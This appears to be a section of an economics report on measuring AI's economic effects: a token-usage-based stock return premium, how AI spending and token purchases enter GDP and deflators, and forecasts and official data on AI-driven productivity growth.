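If revenue per hour typically varies by 30% between similar firms, a study needs about 144 firms in each group to detect a 10% gain. To detect a 1% gain, which is closer to what executives report, it needs about 14,400. Measuring the same firms before and after they adopt AI would reduce these numbers, as would randomising teams within a large company. But a team-level trial could miss bottlenecks elsewhere in the company, such as a legal department that has to approve everything the faster teams produce.

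## What token consumption shows about stock prices

Because a company's share price depends on what investors expect it to earn, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *AI Premium*, used share prices to look for early signs of which firms might gain from AI. Shares that tended to rise in weeks when token use on OpenRouter grew quickly went on to earn higher returns than shares that tended to fall in those weeks. The July version of the paper puts the gap in returns between the most and least sensitive fifths of shares at 64.1 basis points (0.641 percentage points) a week, which compounds to about 39% a year. The September revision, retitled *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, puts it at 60.4 basis points a week, or about 37% a year.

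### From tokens to share returns

OpenRouter gave the researchers anonymous daily records for each account and model from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 380 trillion tokens. Weekly use grew from 11.4 billion to 15.6 trillion tokens over the period. OpenRouter had about 2% of the world's tokens in May 2026, and its share was probably much smaller in 2024.

The researchers first built a weekly index of AI use, which they call the AI factor. It combines growth in tokens, dollars spent and active users, after putting all three on a common scale. The weights (0.665, 0.559 and 0.496) are the ones that best capture their shared movement. The researchers used growth rather than levels because investors already expect AI use to rise, so only unusually fast or slow growth is news to them.

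They then estimated each American share's sensitivity to the factor with a regression on the previous 13 weeks:

share's return = constant + β × AI factor + m × market return + unexplained part

Here β is the share's "AI beta", and m removes the effect of the whole market rising or falling. Both returns are measured above the return on safe assets. Every week from March 2024 to March 2026, the researchers sorted about 3,400 shares into fifths by AI beta and recorded how each fifth did in the following week, with larger companies counting for more. In the revision, the averages over 108 weeks were:

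| AI beta | Lowest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly return above safe assets | −0.16% | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0.28% | 0.44% |

The AI premium is the difference in returns between the highest and lowest fifths of shares. An investor could in principle earn it by buying the highest fifth and betting against the lowest, though the calculation leaves out the cost of trading every week. More of the premium comes from the lowest fifth, where returns were 0.36 points below those of the middle fifth, than from the highest, where they were 0.24 points above.

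### Which AI use goes with the premium

The researchers also built separate factors for different kinds of use and repeated the exercise with each:

| Use included in the factor | Premium in July version (basis points a week) | Premium in September revision |
|---|---|---|
| All use | 64.1 | 60.4 |
| Closed models | 53.4 | 51.6 |
| Open-weight models | 32.3 | 23.0 |
| Established paying accounts | 66.8 | 44.5 |
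| New accounts | 21.9 | 18.5 |
| Experienced users | 59.3 | 54.0 |
| Less experienced users | 29.3 | 31.6 |
| Long prompts | 54.1 | 47.7 |
| Short prompts | 33.0 | 29.6 |

In Yale University's *Analysis of 380 trillion AI tokens reveals how the technology is transforming* (2026), Borri attributes the premium mostly to "sophisticated and professional users". The pattern is consistent, but the differences are uncertain. If the estimates for closed and open-weight models were independent, the 28.6-point gap between them would have a standard error of about 27. Also, an account counts as an "established paying account" after spending only $10 on OpenRouter, so many of these users may be hobbyists.

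The results for agents fit the explanation badly. Requests in which a model called a tool made up 52% of tokens by the end of the period, yet the premium based on their growth was 2.4 basis points, compared with 46.1 for all other use. The revised figures don't support the statement in Yale's press release that there is early evidence that exposure to agents is starting to matter for share values. They don't rule it out either, because the standard error is about 40 basis points.

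### Industries, countries and jobs

Technology companies as a group have an AI beta close to zero. Among ten broad industries, retail has the highest beta and health care the lowest. Among large American companies, AppLovin, whose software helps app developers advertise, has the highest and the vaccine maker Moderna the lowest. According to Michigan Public, the July top five also included the used-car seller Carvana and two energy companies, Expand Energy and Baker Hughes, while the bottom five included the cosmetics company Estée Lauder and the chipmaker ON Semiconductor. In the revision, AMD is also near the bottom, which is surprising because it sells chips for AI and its sales depend directly on AI use. Its position is a reason to be careful about treating the ranking as a list of winners and losers.

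In developed markets outside the United States, the premium was 10 basis points a week, revised down from 17.9 in the July version. It was 5 basis points in emerging markets and negative in China, but neither estimate was statistically significant. Borri and colleagues conclude that the premium is larger where companies and investors are closer to the most advanced AI. In the revised figures, however, the difference between developed and emerging markets is smaller than its margin of error.

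The researchers also used the betas to estimate each occupation's AI exposure. They averaged the betas of the firms in each industry, then averaged those results across the industries that employ each occupation. Occupations one standard deviation higher in interaction and communication had an AI exposure 0.26 standard deviations higher (0.36 in the July version). Occupations that rely on analytical reasoning tended to have lower exposure. In the Yale release, Tsyvinski concludes that "interactive job skills will be rewarded while analytical skills get penalized".

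This goes well beyond the evidence. Under this method, sales staff score high largely because they work in retail, and laboratory technicians score low largely because they work in health care, regardless of what AI does to their tasks. Task and skill measures explain only 2 to 11% of the differences between occupations. Share prices also reflect profits, not wages, so a retailer's shares might rise because AI let it halve its sales staff.

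### Expectations, not use

The study has no data on how many tokens any listed company buys. Carvana could have a high AI beta without using AI, if investors expected cheaper AI to help it later or if its shares happened to rise in the same weeks as OpenRouter's traffic. Yale University similarly explains that exposure means investors expect a company to benefit, not that it benefits today. The premium therefore does not measure productivity.

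Even as a measure of expectations, the higher return on these shares has two possible explanations. Investors may demand it because AI could shift profits between companies in ways that are hard to insure against. Or AI may have improved faster than investors expected, pushing up the shares they thought would benefit. The higher return should continue if it is a reward for risk, but it would stop once expectations caught up if it came from good surprises.

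To separate the two, Borri and colleagues looked at 29 model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. High-beta shares beat low-beta ones by 1.7% between a release and five trading days later. Leaving out the weeks with these releases cut the premium from 60.4 to 34.3 basis points a week. The researchers stress that it remained positive, so release news can't account for all of it. But the excluded weeks, at most 29 of the 108, produced nearly 60% of the total gain, averaging at least 1.3% each. Good surprises would produce this concentration, and they probably explain a large part of the premium.

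### How far the result can be trusted

Two years is a short period for a study of share returns, and these two fell during an AI boom. Resampling blocks of weeks gives a 95% interval of 24 to 97 basis points a week, or about 13 to 65% a year. That interval accounts for chance variation within the period, but not for how returns might differ in a slump.

Finance researchers have found hundreds of patterns that seemed to predict returns, and many weakened or disappeared in later data. The main result here has a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 2.85, well above the usual threshold of about 2. But if researchers tried 100 unrelated and useless factors, the chance of at least one result that strong, positive or negative, would be more than one in three. The researchers reply that the result holds when they build the factor in other ways. A simple average of the three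 growth rates gives 58.5 basis points, tokens alone 49.4 and users alone 39.5. Spending alone gives 35.5, which is not statistically significant, although spending is arguably the best measure of how much customers value AI. All these versions use the same two years of data, so they are no substitute for testing the result on new data.

The betas are also noisy. Returns on shares in the highest and lowest fifths have a standard deviation of about 8% a week, so 13 weeks of data give a standard error of over two percentage points on an estimated effect of about three. Such noise would normally hide a premium rather than create one, and the premium is 46.2 basis points after adjusting for it. Company size affects the result more. The premium falls to 29.3 basis points when every company counts equally, and to a statistically insignificant 18.9 after also adjusting for standard predictors of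 returns, such as company size and recent price gains. Most of the evidence therefore comes from large companies.

The premium could also reflect general enthusiasm for technology shares. To test this, Borri and colleagues estimated the betas again with additional controls:

| Control | Premium (basis points a week) | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 | 2.85 |
| Returns on technology shares | 48.7 | 2.50 |
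| Returns on chip shares | 35.0 | 1.75 |
| Returns on AI and robotics funds | 53.1 | 2.58 |
| Google searches for artificial intelligence | 69.1 | 3.34 |
| Comparison only within industries | 54.1 | 2.87 |

These checks are good evidence that the premium is not just a technology rally. The exception is the chip control, which removes about two-fifths of the premium and takes it below the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the July version, the same control left a premium of 45.4 basis points, with a t-statistic of 2.23.

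OpenRouter's unusual customers are a harder problem. The factor uses growth rates, so a week in early 2024 counts as much as one in 2026, when the platform was over a thousand times larger. In the first week of the data, 91% of requests went to open-weight models. It is hard to see how investors could have learned much about retailers or energy companies from this small group's habits. The researchers accept that developers are overrepresented, but point out that the data cover all the main model makers, so no single company's product launches dominate. Repeating the study with weekly figures from Google or Microsoft would be a much better test.

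### Other measures of exposure

*Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk*, by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, measures a firm's exposure to AI by how much it invests in AI, not by its share price. The shares of firms that invested more became more sensitive to the overall stock market, which did not happen with investment in robotics or other information technology. In standard theory, investors demand a higher return on such shares. The AI premium is also a higher return, but it can't be the same effect, because the regression on OpenRouter's data removes each share's sensitivity to the market.

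Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured how much managers and analysts discussed AI on conference calls. Shen argues that AI's opportunities make firms resemble growth companies, which earn lower expected returns, while uncertainty about regulation raises expected returns. Since one can plausibly argue for either a positive or a negative premium, finding a positive one supports any particular theory less than it might seem to.

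### The fall in AI shares

The share data end in March 2026, so they exclude the sharp fall in AI shares that autumn. That fall doesn't refute the result, because the portfolio that earned the premium is not a bet on AI companies, and its returns had almost no relationship with those of chip shares during the study period. If that continued, a 25% fall in chip shares would change the portfolio's value by only about 0.1%. Occasional large losses would also be consistent with a reward for risk, because investors would have no reason to demand one if such losses never happened.

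The fall matters more for the explanation based on good surprises. If investors became less optimistic about AI, the companies they had expected to benefit should have lost value relative to the others. To check this, researchers would have to continue the same weekly sorting through the autumn. Even then, 35 more weeks would give a standard error of about 37 basis points, too large to reliably distinguish a premium of 60 basis points from zero. They would need about two more years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting a premium of that size.

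## How AI use appears in GDP and national productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the final goods and services a country produces, meaning those that go to households, governments, investment or foreign buyers. It also equals the sum of every firm's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms to make its product. Most of the tokens that firms use are inputs of this kind, so AI can spread widely without raising GDP directly.

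### One million dollars of tokens

Suppose an American firm that prepares households' tax returns buys $1 million worth of tokens from an American AI company. The combined value added of the AI company and its suppliers rises by $1 million. The tax firm's purchases rise by the same amount, so if its sales stay the same, its value added falls by $1 million and GDP doesn't change. Economists call the tokens an intermediate input. Adding them to GDP separately would count them twice, because the price of a tax return already includes their cost.

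What happens to GDP depends on what the tax firm does with the tokens (changes in value added, $ million):

| Result of using the tokens | AI company and suppliers | Tax firm | Other firms | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| The firm sells $1.5 million more with the same staff | +1.0 | +0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| It cancels a $1 million contract with an American call centre | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
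| It cuts $1.5 million in wages, and the staff find no other work | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| It makes the same cut, and the staff find equally productive jobs | +1.0 | −1.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

The table assumes that the AI company's chips and staff would otherwise have been idle, so it shows the largest possible gains. In the fourth row, labour productivity rises although GDP doesn't, because fewer people produce the same output. If a foreign company sells the tokens, the first column counts toward another country's GDP, and buying useless tokens reduces American GDP by $1 million.

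Some AI services count as final products, so they add to GDP as soon as someone pays for them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) gives examples such as a consumer's ChatGPT subscription, a foreign firm's use of a data centre in the United States, and an AI company's purchase of computing power to train a model, which counts as investment. Carpinelli and colleagues expected such sales from new data centres to add about as much to GDP as building the centres had. They had no data on how sales divide between final users and businesses, and assumed that final users bought a large share. That assumption looks weaker now that firms buy so many tokens.

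Programming is a partial exception to the rule for business purchases. Since 1999, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, has counted software that firms write for their own use as investment (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*). Nobody buys this software, so it has no market price. Brookings, a research institute, notes that statistical agencies often value a firm's own AI systems by adding up what they cost to make. If agencies value all in-house software this way, spending $1 million on tokens to write a new program raises recorded investment by $1 million, even if the program is useless. But if the same tokens replace $3 million of programmers' wages on a program the firm would have written anyway, recorded investment falls by $2 million.

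The national accounts also don't consistently record free services such as free chatbots, either as output or as an input to other firms' work, according to BEA's *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity*.

### Data centres and imports

Building a data centre counts as investment, but GDP rises only by the part that domestic firms produce. If a company spends $1 million on a data centre, 75% of it on imports, investment rises by $1 million, imports by $750,000 and GDP by $250,000.

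The 75% figure is an assumption from Furman (2026), *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Imports made up about one percentage point of that. The boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices, which encourage people to spend more.

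These are estimates from one model, and Furman thinks the true import share could be higher, which would make the effect smaller. In the model, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates in response to the extra demand, which holds back housing and other investment. If the boom and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second.

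Technology investment appears to contribute much more to growth when imports are ignored. Furman pointed out that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the growth in American demand in the first half of 2025. After subtracting imports, Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment accounted for around 20% of GDP growth in the first nine months of that year. In the third quarter of 2026, imports of computers and chips roughly offset investment in computers and software, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). That comparison leaves out the buildings and power stations, which are mostly domestic.

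The accounts may subtract too much for imported servers, though. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and other companies make them in Asia. If part of what an American buyer pays for an imported server is Nvidia's profit, the accounts should record that part as an American export. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may not fully do so.

All these figures describe spending on AI. Furman left out any productivity gains from using it, and called the signs of such gains "debatable and not large".

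### The deflator problem

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, or deflator. If spending on AI services doubles while the price of a given quality of service falls by 90%, real output rises 20-fold. If the official index stays flat instead of reflecting the price fall, measured output only doubles.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimated how large this error could be. American spending on AI computing, valued at chip rental prices, rose 2.4-fold, from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. Using the OpenRouter prices that Demirer and colleagues collected, they found that the price per token of the cheapest model at each level of ability fell 35-fold a year. But answers to benchmark questions became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price per answer fell about 16-fold (94%) a year. On their estimate, the real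 output of AI services therefore grew about 39-fold a year (2.4 × 16).

Zhu's index, described earlier, fell by only 40% a year. With that deflator, the same rise in spending means real output grew fourfold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' price index for data processing and hosting hardly changed between October 2025 and February 2026 (*Producer Price Index by Industry*, 2026). That index covers the whole industry, including ordinary web hosting, so it can't be used to judge AI prices. An agency that used it to deflate AI sales would miss nearly all of the improvement.

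Korinek and McKelvey accept that better benchmark scores may not mean proportionally more economic value. If an older model already reads a firm's receipts well enough, the firm saves money when the price of that ability falls by 94%. But a household that pays the same subscription for a much better chatbot probably doesn't get 16 times as much benefit from it.

An error in the deflator for tokens that firms buy changes GDP very little. If statisticians underestimate the real output of AI companies, they also underestimate the real inputs of their customers, and the two errors cancel out in GDP. Measured productivity is then too low for AI companies and too high for their customers.

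The error matters for final sales. Suppose that households and foreigners buy AI services worth 0.1% of American GDP, about $34 billion a year, and the official price index stays flat while the true price falls 16-fold in a year. Measured real GDP growth would then be too low by about 0.1% × ln 16, or 0.28 percentage points a year. This is more than twice the smaller of the two forecasts below for AI's effect on productivity. It is close to an upper limit for sales of that size, because it treats every gain in benchmark scores as a gain in value.

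Token counts measure the quantity of AI use without relying on prices, but they can rise when output does not. If an insurer's model uses 2.2 times as many tokens per claim as last year's did, the count rises 2.2-fold even though the insurer handles the same claims equally well. To measure output, statisticians would need to count finished tasks of a fixed quality, and nobody collects those data.

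### What statistical agencies are doing

Highfill and Samuels write that no line in the American national accounts identifies AI. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz write that the international rulebook, the 2025 System of National Accounts, now treats AI as a distinct asset, but they argue that AI investments, inputs and outputs are still difficult to value. In June 2026, BEA's director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year (Arora 2026). They are meant to cover the production of AI, including data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. BEA economists have also called for data on how much each industry spends on AI, with a deflator that holds quality constant. For tokens, the spending data and the deflator would be the most useful series, because they would let researchers test whether industries that buy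 more AI grow faster.

*Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) recommends that statistical agencies create satellite accounts, separate tables that bring together activity scattered across industries. It also proposes a measure called "AI GDP", which treats AI as a separate economy that imports electricity and chips and sells its output to people. The paper estimates AI GDP at about $250 billion in 2025, under 1% of ordinary GDP. Adding the two figures would double-count AI's contribution to final products, which ordinary GDP already includes.

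### From savings on tasks to national productivity

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy often start from Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. For a small improvement in one activity,

gain in total factor productivity ≈ the activity's share of the economy's costs × the percentage cost saving

If customer service accounts for 2% of all costs and AI makes it 15% cheaper, net of the cost of the AI, total factor productivity rises by 0.3%. This estimate follows from Hulten's theorem, which is useful here because it doesn't require data on token use or on which firms sell to which.

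Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied it in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by what workers earn for them, and that automating 23% of those would be worthwhile within ten years. That makes 4.6% of tasks. For the saving he used 27% of labour costs, the average of the 14% and 40% gains in the two early chatbot experiments on customer service and writing. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so total factor productivity rises by

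4.6% × 27% × 0.54 ≈ 0.7% over ten years

Anthropic estimated in January 2026 that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade. To compare the two, one has to leave the last factor out of Acemoglu's formula, which turns it into a rough estimate for labour productivity. Anthropic added up savings task by task, so the first figure in its column below is only what its result implies if the average saving is 90%:

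| | Acemoglu | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labour costs in the tasks that AI changes | 4.6% | about 20% |
| Labour saved on those tasks | 27% | about 90% |
| Gain in labour productivity over ten years | 1.2% | 18% |
| Gain per year (percentage points) | 0.12 | 1.8 |

The results differ 15-fold because both inputs differ. An implied share of 20% means, in effect, that firms use AI for every task on Acemoglu's list of those it could do. The saving of 90% comes from Claude's own estimates of how long each task would take with and without its help. These estimates imply that people work nine times as fast on requests that require a high-school education to understand, and 12 times as fast on those that require a college degree. No experiment described in this report found speedups close to these. People also probably bring Claude the tasks where it helps most.

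Acemoglu's inputs, however, now look low. They describe chatbots from 2023, while current agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Doubling both his share and his saving gives 0.5 points a year.

Anthropic then lowered its estimate from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 for chat and 1.0 for API use by multiplying each task's time saving by Claude's success rate. This correction is probably too small, because it counts a failed attempt as saving no time, when the user loses the time spent trying and checking. However, the data are from November 2025, and newer models fail less often.

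A further correction allows for tasks that can't replace each other. A teacher who plans lessons faster still has to teach the same number of hours. When Anthropic assumed an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the tasks in a job, the estimate fell to 0.7 to 0.9 points. After also allowing for failures, it was 0.8 points for chat and 0.6 for API use. This correction may also be too small, because the study of programmers described earlier found an elasticity of only 0.25 between code and human effort. If workers can instead shift their time to the tasks that AI speeds up most, the gain is larger than 1.8 points.

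Hulten's theorem is least reliable for large changes, such as a 90% saving. It also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more in the long run than making existing work cheaper.

### The official record

American labour productivity outside farming rose at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew at that rate while hours worked did not change. This was the fastest growth since 2020, but quarterly figures are volatile. The first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6%, according to Mutikani's *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026).

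Growth over the previous four quarters is a better guide. It was 2.4%, revised up from the 2.1% in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That revision of 0.3 percentage points is larger than the annual effect that Acemoglu's inputs imply. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2% since 1947. Manufacturing has not shared in the improvement, and its productivity has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019.

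Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think that most of the improvement began before generative AI and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). Furman similarly told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Over that period, productivity has grown about six points more than it would have at the earlier rate of 1.5% a year, so AI would account for about a twelfth of the extra growth. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same outlet that he found no sign of AI in total factor productivity in 2024 or 2025, and that total factor productivity had fallen in early 2026. Both spoke before the strong third-quarter figures came out.

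A small effect of AI on growth is hard to detect in national data. Suppose AI permanently raises annual growth by half a percentage point, and growth normally varies by about one point from year to year. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1/√n points, so it takes 16 years of data for the half-point increase to equal two standard errors.

Comparing industries can give an answer sooner. Highfill and Samuels compared growth in 61 private industries from 1998 to 2023. They called an industry AI-intensive if it was in the quarter of sectors where the most firms used AI in 2022. These sectors included information, professional services and education. After 2021, total factor productivity in AI-intensive industries grew about 2.1 percentage points a year faster than expected from their earlier trend and from growth in the other industries. Labour productivity grew about 1.3 points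 a year faster than expected.

These gains are too large to credibly attribute to AI. Only about 5% of firms said they used it to produce goods or services in 2022. Even if AI users accounted for a quarter of output in the AI-intensive industries, their productivity would have had to grow more than eight percentage points a year faster to explain the result. The comparison after 2021 also relies on 11 industries over two years, when the economy was still recovering from the pandemic. Highfill and Samuels call their results preliminary. When they instead chose the AI-intensive sectors by AI use in 2018, finance replaced education, and the gain in total factor productivity fell to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

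### Why the effect might be small so far

Firms may need years to reorganise before AI raises their productivity. Furman told Yicai that productivity falls at some firms because they have people working out how to use AI who don't yet produce anything extra. Most firms have hardly started, and perhaps a tenth have made large gains. Economists call an early fall in productivity followed by a rise a J-curve. *米国における産業AIの台頭* (himaginary, 2025) reports that McElheran and colleagues found this pattern in American factories that adopted industrial AI. Their data are from 2017 and 2021, before generative AI was widespread. If this delay is the main reason gains have been limited so far, early heavy users should first fall behind similar firms and then overtake them.

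Computers are the usual precedent for AI. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow joked about the missing productivity gains from information technology, and economists took about 13 years to agree that it had contributed a lot to growth. But Highfill and Samuels point out that much of that contribution came from making computers and investing in them. Economists found little evidence that using computers raised productivity beyond that. This history is a reason to be patient about AI, but it doesn't guarantee that firms using AI will eventually see large gains.

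If mismeasurement were hiding AI's gains from national statistics, firms would still see higher sales or lower costs in their own accounts. The executive surveys described earlier don't fit this well, because most executives saw little change at their own firms. National statistics could still miss benefits to households, especially from free chatbots. If so, better deflators would raise measured growth for past years as well as future ones.

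Narrow use of AI explains more. The 1.8% gain calculated earlier assumes that AI saves a quarter of the time on the tasks people use it for, and that people use all the saved time productively. Spread over the period since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, it comes to about half a point a year. Furman's total of 0.5 points would require AI to save only about a tenth of the time on those tasks. If narrow use is the explanation, gains should be large in a few firms and occupations, and the national effect should grow as more people use AI for more of their work.

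The effect per hour of use may also be small, because people check the output, produce things nobody needs, or wait for colleagues who work no faster than before. In that case, heavy users would not pull ahead of others even after several years, and token use would keep rising without an increase in finished work. The study of programmers found that code grew far more than releases, which fits this explanation but also fits a delay that ends once firms speed up their reviews.

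Wider use would help separate these explanations. If the share of work hours with AI tripled over the next two years and the saving stayed at a quarter, productivity would rise by roughly another 3.5%, or more than 1.5 points a year. An effect that large would be hard to miss, even in data this noisy. If it didn't appear, either the saving per hour is much smaller than experiments suggest, or firms are still losing most of it elsewhere.
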